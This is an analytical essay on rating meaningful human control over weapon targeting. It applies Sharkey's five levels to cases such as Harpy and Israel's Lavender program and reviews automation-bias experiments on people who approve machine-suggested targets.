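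To find out whether the crew of an automated air-defence gun can veto an attack, an assessor can ask how much time passes between the gun selecting a target and firing, and whether any crew has stopped it in that time during an exercise. If no crew has, the crew controls what is attacked mainly by deciding when to switch the gun on and which part of the sky it covers. Those decisions are important enough to describe separately alongside the rating.

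### A loitering weapon: Harpy

Harpy, the Israeli weapon that circles over an area and attacks radars, is at Level 5 if it works as its maker has advertised. Saxon's reason is that the last human decision is to launch it, and that decision is not a judgment about a target. The launch crew may not have known about a radar that switches on two hours into the flight.

But the maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, told Saxon in emails in June 2015 that a "man-in-the-loop" takes part every time the system acquires a target, and that its current systems cannot loiter. Saxon compares this with the company's publicity, which advertises autonomous loitering and attack.

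The dispute is partly about facts, so an assessor should ask the company what happens when a radar begins to transmit while the weapon is in the air, rather than try to settle the dispute by interpreting "man-in-the-loop". If a person must approve the attack, the weapon is at Level 3. If nobody has to do anything, it is at Level 5. A system that can do either has two ratings, and a buyer should find out who can change the mode and whether the crew can do so in flight.

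### Where the level is open to dispute

The hardest ratings arise when a person's decision covers more than one target.

In the first of these cases, a person activates a weapon over an area. DiNapoli discusses the US Air Force's "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft meant to fly with a crewed fighter. The then Air Force Secretary said the fighter's pilot is "essentially calling plays". DiNapoli argues that whether the pilot is in the loop depends on where one draws the loop. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a person who only gives the initial order to be out of the loop. DiNapoli also cites Joseph Chapa, an American defence official, who argued that one could describe the human role in the same imaginary drone swarm as in, on or out of the loop.

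A better test is whether somebody knew of the particular target when the weapon was launched. If a crew has found a radar on a hill and launches a Harpy with a search area that covers only the hill, the attack can be at Level 1, because people chose that radar and the weapon only has to find it again. If the same crew sends the same weapon along fifty kilometres of coast to destroy any radar that transmits, the attack is at Level 5. An intermediate case is a crew that believes there are three radars in a valley but can't locate them. That attack is also at Level 5, because the program selects which emitter to hit and would attack a fourth as readily as the other three. The Dutch government would still count careful planning as part of human control, but that concerns whether the control is enough, which the rating does not determine.

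Batch approval is harder to rate from outside. Suppose an officer sees forty targets on one screen and approves them all with one click. If she examined each of them first, the click is only a convenience and every attack is at Level 3. If she examined only five, she approved those five and, in effect, vouched for the program's accuracy on the other thirty-five. If four of the forty are wrong, a random sample of five will contain none of the four about 57% of the time, and she would then approve the errors. Whether she can reject one target without cancelling the whole batch also matters. If she can't, refusing one bad target means giving up thirty-six good ones, which puts her under pressure to accept.

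American policy defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected, as Saxon reports. An operator who selects a group may know every member of it or none. The label "semi-autonomous" is therefore not enough to place a weapon at one of Sharkey's levels, because the level also depends on whether the operator knows the individual targets.

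Approving a class of target in advance, for example every launcher of a given type, is the widest of these decisions. If no one approves the individual attack, the system is at Level 5. There is a fair argument that approving a class is still serious human control, since lawyers and commanders may spend weeks defining it, far longer than anyone spends on a single target during a battle. That work is worth recording separately, but it concerns launchers in general, and nobody has considered whether a particular launcher is parked beside a clinic at the time of the attack.

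### Level by design and level in use

An assessor who answers the five questions from a system's manual learns its level by design, the level its procedures prescribe. Asking the people on shift the same questions gives the level in use, the level at which they actually work. If the operators of a Level 2 system always take the first entry on the list, they are working at Level 3. Operators can also exercise more control than the procedures prescribe, as when an officer ignores a list she distrusts and finds her own targets.

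A Level 3 system is hard to classify when its operators approve whatever target it proposes. Unlike a Level 5 weapon, it cannot attack without an operator's approval, but the program alone chooses the targets. "Level 3 by design, Level 5 in use" is the most accurate description, since the scale concerns the choice of target.

The best-known allegation of such a gap concerns Lavender, a program the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, reporting with the news site Local Call, cited six Israeli intelligence officers who said the military had used Lavender to generate tens of thousands of human targets whom it suspected of belonging to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The extract in Longreads (2024) adds that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the program's lists, without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence.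 One source, who said staff often acted as a "rubber stamp", normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure the target was male.

On this account, the officer decided whether the target was a man, but the program had already determined whether he was a fighter. The 20-second figure comes from one person's description of their own practice, and the extract does not show how many others worked the same way.

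Israel denied the account. Its military, the IDF, told the *Guardian* that it directs strikes only at military targets and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions. The Conversation reports that the IDF called the system "simply a database" and said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions. The word "must" states a rule, so it describes the level by design, whereas the officers described what people did. Both statements could be true, so the denial does not settle the level in use. The "database" claim is a stronger denial, because if analysts only looked people up in Lavender, it did not nominate anyone.

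Later reporting cast doubt on the 20-second figure. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the early reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted. They cite Dwoskin's (2024) *Washington Post* investigation, *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*. They make this point in a footnote to a study of American cadets and say that the controversy is outside the paper's scope.

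According to Ynet's summary, the *Post*'s investigation raised concerns about civilian casualties and weakened human intelligence work, so it did not vindicate the Israeli military. The Jerusalem Post reports the military's reply that the process was "human-led" and that claims that its use of AI endangers lives were "off the mark". The explanation about confidence levels does not resolve the problem either. If commanders set a threshold and officers accepted everyone above it, the commanders approved a class of people in advance, and the individual attacks were closer to Level 5 than to Level 3. If analysts examined each person above the threshold, the attacks were at Level 3.

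*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to outsiders. For now, Lavender can defensibly be classed as Level 3 by design, if it did nominate people, but its level in use is disputed.

### What the hours allow

An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target could approve 2,160 in a 12-hour shift, assuming no breaks or other duties. At 30 minutes each, the officer could approve 24. These figures are illustrative, and some targets would need far longer than 30 minutes.

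It would take 90 officers at the slower pace to match one at the faster, but an armed force can choose to employ 90 officers. The Conversation reports that an Israeli intelligence source told another outlet that having a person review every AI-generated target in Gaza was "not feasible at all". If there were 20,000 targets, the low end of "tens of thousands", reviewing each for 30 minutes would take 10,000 hours, or 28 officers working 12-hour shifts every day for a month. That is a lot of skilled people to find during a war, and some targets would move before they were reviewed, but it is hard to call the task impossible.

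By the same calculation, a high rate of strikes does not necessarily mean that reviewers hurried. After three weeks, the American campaign in Iran had settled at between 300 and 500 targets a day, according to a think-tank estimate reported by Newsmax. At 30 minutes each, 500 targets would take 250 hours to review, which 21 officers could do in a 12-hour shift. The thousand targets on the first day would have needed 42 officers. Strike totals do not include the number of reviewers, so they cannot show whether the reviews were rushed.

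There is also weaker evidence of hurry. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the time operators had to review the intelligence was "exceedingly small", but he gave no figure. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Cooper's claim that AI cut processes from hours or days to seconds is ambiguous. If the software saved time that staff used to spend collecting and forwarding data, commanders could have had longer to think about each target.

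Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people, where the earlier cell had more than 2,000. Army leaders hope that firing units will make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 had to make them all, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, or 36 if every decision needed two people.

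### Signs that the level has slipped

An organisation that runs a Level 2 or Level 3 system can check its own records for signs that human control is slipping, but none of the usual signs is reliable alone.

Time per decision is the easiest measure to collect, since the software can log when a suggestion appears and when the officer answers. An officer who signs a file after two analysts have worked on it all morning could reasonably take 20 seconds, and a long time may mean only that she left the window open while she did something else. Averages are especially misleading. If an officer makes 45 decisions in ten seconds each and spends an hour on each of another five, her average is over six minutes, although she barely looked at nine targets out of ten. The log should show the spread of times and whether she opened the evidence.

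The share of suggestions that people reject is a more relevant measure, but it depends on the quality of the suggestions. If a program is right 99 times out of 100, an officer who handles 24 targets a shift will see a wrong one about every four shifts, so several days without a rejection would not be alarming. But she is also most likely to stop checking when the program is this reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A high rejection rate doesn't guarantee that officers are using judgment either, because it may come from algorithm aversion or from officers rejecting sound targets when no aircraft is free.

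Planted errors avoid this difficulty because the organisation knows the right answer in advance. Supervisors put false targets into the queue, with a safeguard that stops any approved one from reaching a weapon, and count how many the operators catch. They should include sound targets too, or an operator who refuses everything will score perfectly. Small tests give imprecise results, so an operator who catches eight out of ten planted errors might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 44% to 97% (95% confidence interval). Operators who know they are being tested will also look harder than usual.

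More basically, planted errors test only for mistakes an operator could notice. If the program and the operator rely on the same outdated file, the operator may catch every planted error and still approve a strike on a building whose use changed years ago. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Such a check could start with the damage assessments that Maven can store for each strike. But if an assessment records only that the bomb destroyed the building, a mistaken strike will look like a success.

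## What a person needs in order to deliberate about a target

A supervisor can learn from the logs how long an officer looked at a target, but not how she thought about it. Sharkey bases his view of what control weapons need on research into human decisions, and his levels rank weapons by the kind of thinking they allow. At Level 1 the person reasons about the target from the start. At Level 2 she can still do so if she has time to study the candidate targets. At Level 3 she starts from the target the program has chosen, at Level 4 she also has a deadline, and at Level 5 nobody thinks about the particular target. He presents the psychology behind this ranking as well established, although psychologists still dispute parts of it.

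### Fast and slow reasoning

Sharkey relies on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between automatic reasoning (System 1) and deliberative reasoning (System 2). Automatic reasoning is fast and takes little effort, and people use it for practised activities such as cycling and tennis. Deliberative reasoning is slow, and people need it for tasks such as making a diplomatic decision. Automatic reasoning comes first, and a person can override it only by attending to the problem.

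*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) illustrates automatic thinking with a puzzle. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people immediately think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. About half the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard got it wrong, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective ones. These students could do the arithmetic, but the first answer felt right and they didn't check it.

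Sharkey lists four weaknesses of automatic reasoning that make it dangerous in an attack. First, people suppress doubt, so an operator who sees a possible legitimate target in ambiguous circumstances becomes certain that it is one. Second, people invent causes and intentions, so someone watching men load muckrakes onto a truck may conclude that they are loading rifles. Third, people favour confirmation, so an operator who reasons only automatically will probably accept a target that a computer suggests and then notice whatever supports it. Fourth, people ignore absent evidence, so an observer who sees a man firing a rifle takes him for a fighter if the observer doesn't check the surroundings and see the wolf hunting the man's goats.

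The rakes and the wolf are invented examples, and the two observers' mistakes need different remedies. The first observer has misread the picture, so a sharper image might correct her. The second has read it correctly, since the man really is firing a rifle, but needs a wider view. Extra time helps neither of them unless they use it to get new information.

### Five conditions and how to check them

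From this, Sharkey concludes that a commander or operator needs five things for meaningful control. ICRAC's *Technical statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control* (2014), which Denise Garcia delivered at the United Nations in Geneva that May, contains an earlier version that groups the same requirements into three. The 2018 version requires the person to be aware of the target area "at the time of initiating a specific attack", so even a good briefing the day before is not enough. An assessor can check each condition by looking something up or observing it.

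| Condition | Question for the assessor | Where to find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full awareness of the target area when starting the attack | How old was the newest information about the target and its surroundings, and did this person look at it? | Time stamps on the images, the area they covered, and the log of what she opened |
| Ability to notice and react to changes since planning | If a bus stopped beside the target after planning, would she find out before the weapon hit? | An exercise in which the organisers stage such a change |
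| Active mental participation | Can she give reasons for the attack, other than that somebody or something proposed it? | Reasons she wrote down before approving, and an interview about what would have changed her mind |
| Time to deliberate | How many minutes did she have for this target, once other tasks are subtracted? | The queue of decisions and the shift roster |
| A means of rapidly suspending or aborting | Until what moment could she have stopped the attack? | A timed trial, from her order to the weapon's response |

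Participation is the hardest to check, because people can invent good reasons afterwards for a decision they made without any, so they need to record their reasons before they approve an attack. The time a person needs also depends on what she has to weigh. Sharkey wants her to consider the nature of the target, whether an attack is necessary and appropriate, and its likely incidental and possible accidental effects. A lone radar in a desert might take a few minutes to assess, while a command post under a block of flats could take most of a day.

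Horowitz and Scharre (2015) responded to the 2014 version of the conditions in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security. They think the conditions are unrealistic because people have attacked without full awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and nobody can call back a thrown rock. Applied strictly, the conditions would outlaw weapons as old as the sling. Horowitz and Scharre ask instead that operators make informed, conscious decisions, know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful, and have proper training and a tested weapon.

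Sharkey's condition that there be a means of aborting the attack, as worded, can hardly be necessary for acceptable control if a rifle cannot meet it, unless he is prepared to condemn the rifle. But there is still good reason to want a means of aborting when a weapon flies for a long time, because the scene may have changed since the officer approved the attack. Long-range weapons are also the easiest to equip with a recall signal.

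Horowitz and Scharre prefer "adequate" awareness to "full" awareness, but that standard also has a problem. An army that has always worked from three-day-old photographs can call them adequate. Setting a maximum age for the information in advance, for each type of target, would give an assessor something to check against.

The conditions are also written as if one person ran the whole attack. Horowitz and Scharre, like Saxon, point to pilots who strike targets that others have chosen. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018) uses a similar case, a crewed F-16 attacking a military compound with GPS-guided bombs, to test the assumption that an operator has meaningful control simply because he controls the weapon directly. In such an attack the staff may have the time and do the thinking, while only the pilot can still hold back the bomb, so no individual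 meets all five conditions. Horowitz and Scharre accept this and hold each person responsible for his or her own part. That is reasonable if the people involved can reach each other. A pilot who sees a bus beside the target needs to know whether the planners expected it, and an assessor should check that the pilot could have asked them.

### Experts who decide quickly

Some people decide fast and well. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied commanders of firefighting crews. Under time pressure, the commanders usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare just two. Each commander used more than a decade of experience to recognise the kind of fire, came up with a plausible response, and imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. If he found a flaw he modified the response, and if he couldn't fix it he moved on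 to the next most plausible one. Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision, and researchers have since found the same pattern in other work, including military command.

This evidence suggests that a quick decision can be careful and that a commander can choose well without a list of options. It doesn't refute Sharkey, because Kahneman and Klein count the imagined run-through as deliberate reasoning. The fire commander and an operator at Level 3 both consider a single option, but the commander draws on his own experience of fires, while the operator is given hers by a program that may have relied on data she has never seen.

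Kahneman had long studied the errors of intuition and Klein its successes. They expected to disagree when they began their joint article, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. There must be valid cues, meaning signs that are reliably linked to what the expert is judging, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. They don't accept the expert's confidence as evidence that an intuition is sound, because people can't tell which of their own intuitions come from skill.

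### Whether targeting teaches good intuition

Kahneman and Klein describe warfare, like poker, as very uncertain but with valid cues, so the best moves reliably improve the chances of success. This is more plausible for tactics than for identifying targets. They also warn that expertise is usually partial, so a professional skilled at one part of a job may have no skill at another. An officer who is very good at moving tanks may be no better than a novice at telling a farmer from a fighter.

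Recognising military equipment in a picture is a favourable case for learning. The shape of a rocket launcher is fairly stable, and an instructor can show a trainee thousands of pictures and give the right answer after each one. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by Shanteau that lists photo interpreters among the professions in which people develop real expertise, and intelligence analysts among those whose experienced members perform poorly.

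Working out whether a particular man is a fighter is closer to the analysts' job. The signs, such as whom he telephones and where he sleeps, are weaker, and after a strike nobody may ever establish who he was. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who checked his intuitions about which patients were about to develop typhoid by feeling their tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. An army that recorded every man it killed as a fighter would mislead its analysts in much the same way, because every judgment that led to a killing would seem correct.

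Quick judgments are less reliable when an enemy can manipulate them. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) call an environment "hostile" to quick judgment when other people work out which cues trigger it and arrange those cues to their own advantage. Their examples are advertisements and supermarket layouts. Armies do the same with decoys and camouflage, so a crew that has learned to fire at long tubes on trucks may fire at a truck carrying drainpipes.

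Few air defence crews ever face a real attack. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with some of the navy's most advanced technology, mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner, and the navy then set up a research programme on decisions under stress. Simulators can give crews some of the practice they lack. An assessor who hears that an operator "has the experience" should ask how many times she has made this kind of judgment and then learned whether she was right, and how soon she found out.

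People who think slowly also have trouble with weak cues. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, most of them in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgments with those of a formula or rule. The formula or rule did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in eight, and there was no difference in the other 65. Much of the advantage came from consistency, because people often judge the same case differently on different days. These results are a fair argument for letting a program help to find targets. But a good algorithm also needs a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change enough to make it obsolete. An army trying to identify fighters in a new war would struggle to meet any of these requirements. Kahneman and Klein want people to keep supervising the algorithm even when the requirements are met.

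### The dispute over two kinds of thinking

Some psychologists doubt that reasoning divides into two kinds. In *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) object to sorting mental processes into one type that is conscious, intentional, controllable and demanding, and another that is none of these. They argue that nobody has shown that these features go together. One of their counterexamples, quoted in the forum post *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, is the bat-and-ball puzzle. People think of "10 cents" only if they intend to solve the puzzle, so the answer is intentional. But no experimenter has found a way to make them think of a different number first, so it is also uncontrollable.

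Evans and Stanovich defend the distinction between automatic and deliberate reasoning but had already given up much of it. They dropped the names System 1 and System 2, which wrongly suggest exactly two systems in the brain. They hold that deliberate reasoning differs because it uses working memory, the limited store in which people hold information while they think, and because it lets people reason about hypothetical situations. They treat speed and error as only typical features, and call it a fallacy to blame fast thinking for all bias and to assume slow thinking is always correct. With three colleagues, they answered the critics in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues, 2018), which maintains that the theory needs only one defining difference. Melnikoff and Bargh replied that a defining difference predicts nothing if no other differences accompany it,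 and quoted passages in which the same opponents still describe one type as fast and the other as slow.

This dispute weakens Sharkey's primer on psychology, which ties speed to error more closely than even the theory's defenders now do. It weakens his argument about weapons less, because that argument doesn't require two systems, only evidence that people who are rushed or overloaded make the errors on his list more often. Some evidence supports this. In experiments that Evans and Stanovich review, people judged whether conclusions followed logically from premises. They accepted 71% of invalid arguments with a believable conclusion and only 10% of those with an unbelievable one. People under time pressure, or with something else to keep in mind, relied more on belief and less on logic. Evans and Stanovich argue that if time pressure had only made the task harder, people would have guessed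 at random. Logic puzzles are very different from targeting decisions, but an officer who expects to find rocket launchers in a village is also judging a conclusion that she already finds believable.

Research on anchoring shows that thinking slowly does not always help. People who are first asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 go on to give much higher estimates than people first asked about $30,000. Kahneman and Klein expect the two groups' estimates to differ by about $35,000. People make the estimate deliberately, but the first number has already influenced which cars come to mind. A program that displays "90% match" beside a building could influence an analyst in the same way, even if she then studies the building for an hour. She would do better to write down her own view before she sees the score.

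### Level 1 without the conditions, Level 2 with them

Sharkey's description of Level 1 includes all five conditions, but his one-line definition requires only that a person deliberate about the target before the attack. Suppose an artillery officer finds a command post on a three-day-old photograph, thinks about it for two hours and orders a barrage. She meets two of the five conditions, because she took an active part and had enough time. But she doesn't know who has entered the building since the photograph was taken, she would not see a bus pull up outside it, and she can't recall the shells. If an assessor applied the longer description, her attack would not fit any level. It is more useful to keep the short definition and record next to the rating which of the five conditions were met.

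A person at Level 2 can meet all five, or come as close as anyone does in war. For example, a drone crew's software might flag three sheds. The crew watches them for a day, finds that children play in two, and chooses the third. It keeps the camera on the shed until the missile lands and can steer the missile into an empty field if somebody approaches. This crew has much better control than the artillery officer at Level 1. Sharkey thinks Level 2 could be acceptable if operators demonstrably deliberate.

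The same reasoning applies to Level 3, which Sharkey calls unacceptable. If the software had flagged only one shed, a crew that watched it for just as long, with the same camera and the same chance to divert the missile, would have met the five conditions equally well. His rejection of Level 3 therefore depends on a claim beyond those conditions, that operators who start from a program's choice usually fall into automation bias. Experimenters have tested that claim.

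## Evidence on people who choose from, or approve, a machine's suggestions

Sharkey rejects Level 3 on the basis of a study of a screen for controlling Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators were significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. His description matches an experiment Cummings and Guerlain ran while deciding how much of the missile controller's job to automate.

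### The Tomahawk experiment

Cummings and Guerlain were designing a screen for a job that nobody yet had, redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight when, for example, an enemy launcher switched on its radar. They divided the decision into stages and looked for the right step for each on the ten-step scale, where step 10 leaves the whole decision to the computer. They assigned the routine search for suitable missiles to the computer, at step 7. For comparing those missiles and predicting the results of each choice, they considered only steps 1 and 2. For the final confirmation, they marked steps 1, 5 and 6 as possible, although they worried about automation bias at steps 5 and 6.

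The researchers still had to decide whether the screen should recommend a missile or only show the candidates, and they tested this on paper. Seventy students from an engineering class at the University of Virginia had about an hour and a half of training and then took a quiz on reading the display. Six did badly and did not continue. The other 64 each heard a briefing, saw a projected map of missiles and targets, and received a printed matrix with missiles down the side and targets across the top. A number in brackets showed that a missile could still switch to that target, and how much time remained to decide. The student circled an answer while a classmate timed the decision with a stopwatch.

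Each student did this twice, once with each of two sheets. On one sheet, a small symbol beside each candidate missile showed how well it suited the new target, from white for a poor fit to black for the best, which in effect ranked the three missiles. The other sheet had no symbols. Half the students also received intelligence that the ranking could not take into account and that made the top-ranked missile the wrong choice.

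The ranking made students much faster (p < .001). If it had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand experiments. Students were no faster or slower when the ranking was wrong than when it was right. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the sheets with and without symbols (p = .222). But students with a wrong ranking gave the right answer less often than students with a correct one (p = .024), which appears to be the finding Sharkey reports.

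Cummings and Guerlain's result is weaker evidence of automation bias than it sounds, because the students with the wrong ranking also had a harder problem. They had to notice the extra intelligence and work out what followed from it, and some of them might have missed it even without a ranking. A comparison with students who received the same intelligence but no ranking would help to settle this, but Cummings and Guerlain do not report one. Their significance test is also meant for paired answers, such as two answers from the same person, whereas each student saw either a right ranking or a wrong one. They say that the result does not establish cause and effect.

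They still changed the design because of the result. In the next prototype, the program would find every missile that could do the job, and the controller would choose among them without a recommendation. On the ten-step scale, the search is at step 7 and the choice is at step 1. They planned to reconsider recommendations once people had practised with the prototype.

The experiment also fits Level 3 poorly. The students chose among three ranked missiles, which is closer to Level 2. Cummings and Guerlain put the ranked sheet at step 2, although elsewhere in the same paper they put a recommendation of the best three missiles at step 4. The briefing assigned the students a target, and nobody had to ask whether attacking it was lawful. At most, the experiment supports Sharkey's warning that people at Level 2 may accept the top entry of a ranked list.

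### The article Sharkey cites

Sharkey's footnote for the Tomahawk finding cites a different work, Cummings's *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006). That paper discusses how computer advice affects people's sense of responsibility and reports no Tomahawk experiment. It cites her 2004 conference paper for the claim that automation bias is especially troublesome under time pressure. Sharkey's summary fits the classroom test so closely that he was probably describing that test, perhaps by way of the conference paper.

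Cummings describes a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which 40 people monitored simple gauges while also doing a tracking task. Of the 40, 39 followed incorrect directions from the automation, although other signs contradicted those directions and the participants could have checked. They received a direction to follow or ignore, as at Level 3, instead of a set of options. The tracking task competed for their attention, as other tasks often do in a command post, but they were reading gauges and nothing serious depended on their answers.

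Cummings thinks a screen can create a "moral buffer", putting psychological distance between an operator and the people the weapon kills, and that the operator may come to treat the computer as the one who decided. She cites an interview study in which 29 male computer science students held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. Such a buffer would be a reason to distrust Level 3 even if approvers caught most mistakes, because an officer who approves a program's choice can more easily feel that she didn't make it. But Cummings offers this as a possibility, and none of the research she cites tested it on people who approve attacks.

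Cummings also reports that in flight simulations Skitka and colleagues ran in 2000, people who had to justify their strategies and results followed wrong advice less often, missed fewer problems that the automation had not flagged, and did better overall. This supports making an approver write down her reasons. The case for adding a second signature, the usual safeguard, is weaker, because people tend to feel less responsible for a task when they work in a group. Cummings therefore suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision, though she acknowledges that researchers know much less about what happens to moral responsibility when a group works through a computer. A colonel who checks an analyst's choice may catch her mistakes, or each may assume that the other has checked.

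### One diagnosis, accepted or refused

A closer parallel to Level 3 comes from a simulated spacecraft. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to supervise an automatic life-support system. When a part failed, an alarm came on, and the student had to work out which of nine faults had occurred and send the right repair order. Fourteen students did this without help. The other 42 were split evenly among three versions of an automated aid. The first only named the fault, the second also listed the actions to take, and the third named the fault and carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed the diagnosis.

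Students with an aid could check its diagnosis by clicking on the relevant readings, usually two to four. Manzey and colleagues told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check it. During the test, the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Six of the 14 students whose aid gave only a diagnosis followed the wrong one, as did seven of the 14 whose aid also listed actions and five of the 14 whose aid made the repair. Of the 14 students working without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

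Manzey and colleagues conclude that this kind of error did not depend on the degree of automation. With so few students in each group, they could have missed a large difference. Five of the 14 students with the most automated aid accepted its wrong diagnosis, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 65%. The three versions of the aid also differed only in what happened after the diagnosis. Each named a single fault, so if the fault stands for the target, all three belong at Level 3. The experiment therefore gives some support for treating steps 4 and 5 of the ten-step scale as one level. It can't show whether a list of possible faults would have been safer, because no student received one.

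The degree of automation affected how thoroughly the students checked. Those with the most automated aid sent their repair orders after about 21 seconds on average, against about 28 seconds for the other two aided groups. On the most complicated faults, where a proper check meant trying out control actions as well as reading values, they skipped more of the check. People seem to check less when checking is laborious and approving takes a click. An officer who has to phone another unit to confirm a building's use is in a similar position.

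Eighteen students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to see unequivocally that it was wrong. Students who caught the error slowed down at the contradictory readings, but those who missed it moved through them at their usual pace.

To find out why, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students, all using the most automated aid, and stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. Eleven accepted it, six of them without checking enough. The other five had looked at everything necessary, but when asked what they had seen, four could not report it correctly. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it had been much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway.

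An organisation that checked its approvers only by logging which files they opened would have found no fault with 11 of the 18 students who went wrong in the first experiment. The time an officer spends on each file is more informative if the supervisor compares cases. An officer who takes as long over a file with contradictory evidence as over a straightforward one may not be taking in what she reads.

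The second experiment also tested whether people learn from seeing an aid fail. Half the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, two of these 44 students accepted it, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. Whether the aid had been right five or 20 times beforehand made no significant difference. The students who had seen an early failure took about 20 correct diagnoses to regain their trust in the aid, but they kept checking carefully, opening 97% of the necessary readings against 92% for the others. Supervisors can plant errors to measure how many mistakes operators catch, and these results suggest that planted errors may also teach operators to catch them. Sessions lasted two hours at most, so the experiment does not show whether one early failure would still keep an officer alert a year later.

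The same experiments provide a good argument for Level 3. Students diagnosed nearly 100% of the ordinary faults correctly with an aid and about 91% without one. In the first experiment, the aid was available for three blocks containing 19 faults. At these rates, an unaided student would make about 1.7 mistakes over those 19 faults and an aided student about 0.4, including the mistakes the aid caused. If aided students kept accepting wrong diagnoses at the same rate, the aid would have to be wrong about one time in five before they did worse than students without it. A person who approves a reliable program's suggestions can therefore make fewer mistakes than a person who works alone, and Sharkey's blanket rejection of Level 3 does not allow for that.

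Somebody would first have to establish that the program is that reliable on real targets, in the war where the army is using it. The Berlin experimenters knew the right diagnosis for every fault, but an army may not know the right decision for every strike. The calculation also counts every mistake equally, while the law treats approving an attack on a family's house very differently from overlooking a rocket launcher.

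### How specific the advice is

Manzey and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments which suggest that the form of the advice matters more than their own results indicate. In one, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) studied pilots dealing with ice building up on the aircraft. One aid told the pilot whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and another also recommended what to do about it. Pilots did better with either aid than with none when it was right, and worse when it was wrong. Wrong information did more harm when it came with a recommendation. Pilots mostly followed the aid even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. According to Cummings and Guerlain, Sarter and Schroeder concluded that designers should display the situation without recommending an action unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

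In a simulated command and control task, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared an aid that only supplied information with three that helped with the decision to different degrees. All the aids improved decisions when they were accurate. When the aids were wrong, people made less accurate decisions than people with no aid, and accuracy fell most when the aid recommended a specific decision as the best one.

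This is the best experimental support for treating Level 3 as riskier than Level 2, since a program at Level 3 singles out one target. But it does not show that every Level 2 system is safe, because a ranked list is also Level 2 and singles out the target at the top. The two experiments support a different kind of Level 2 display, which shows the person the possible targets and the evidence for each without marking any as the best, much like the matrix without symbols that Cummings and Guerlain chose for their prototype.

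*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared approval with full automation and with manual control. In the approval condition, which is Level 3, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots made larger tracking errors when they did everything by hand than under either form of automation. They responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept the release decision than when the computer made it too. The experimenters recommended leaving weapon release to the pilot. Their measures show how alert and busy the pilots were, but not whether they would have refused a wrong target.

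### Aircraft silhouettes and West Point cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the question in a much larger group, 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. Horowitz and Kahn argue that members of the public are fair stand-ins because relatively junior personnel would do this job with a decision aid.

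As Horowitz and Kahn expected, people's reliance on AI varied nonlinearly with how much they knew about it. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, those with a little more relied on it too much, and the tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course on AI might therefore move military officers from mild suspicion to overconfidence. But the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone, so the effect of a course remains a guess.

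Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

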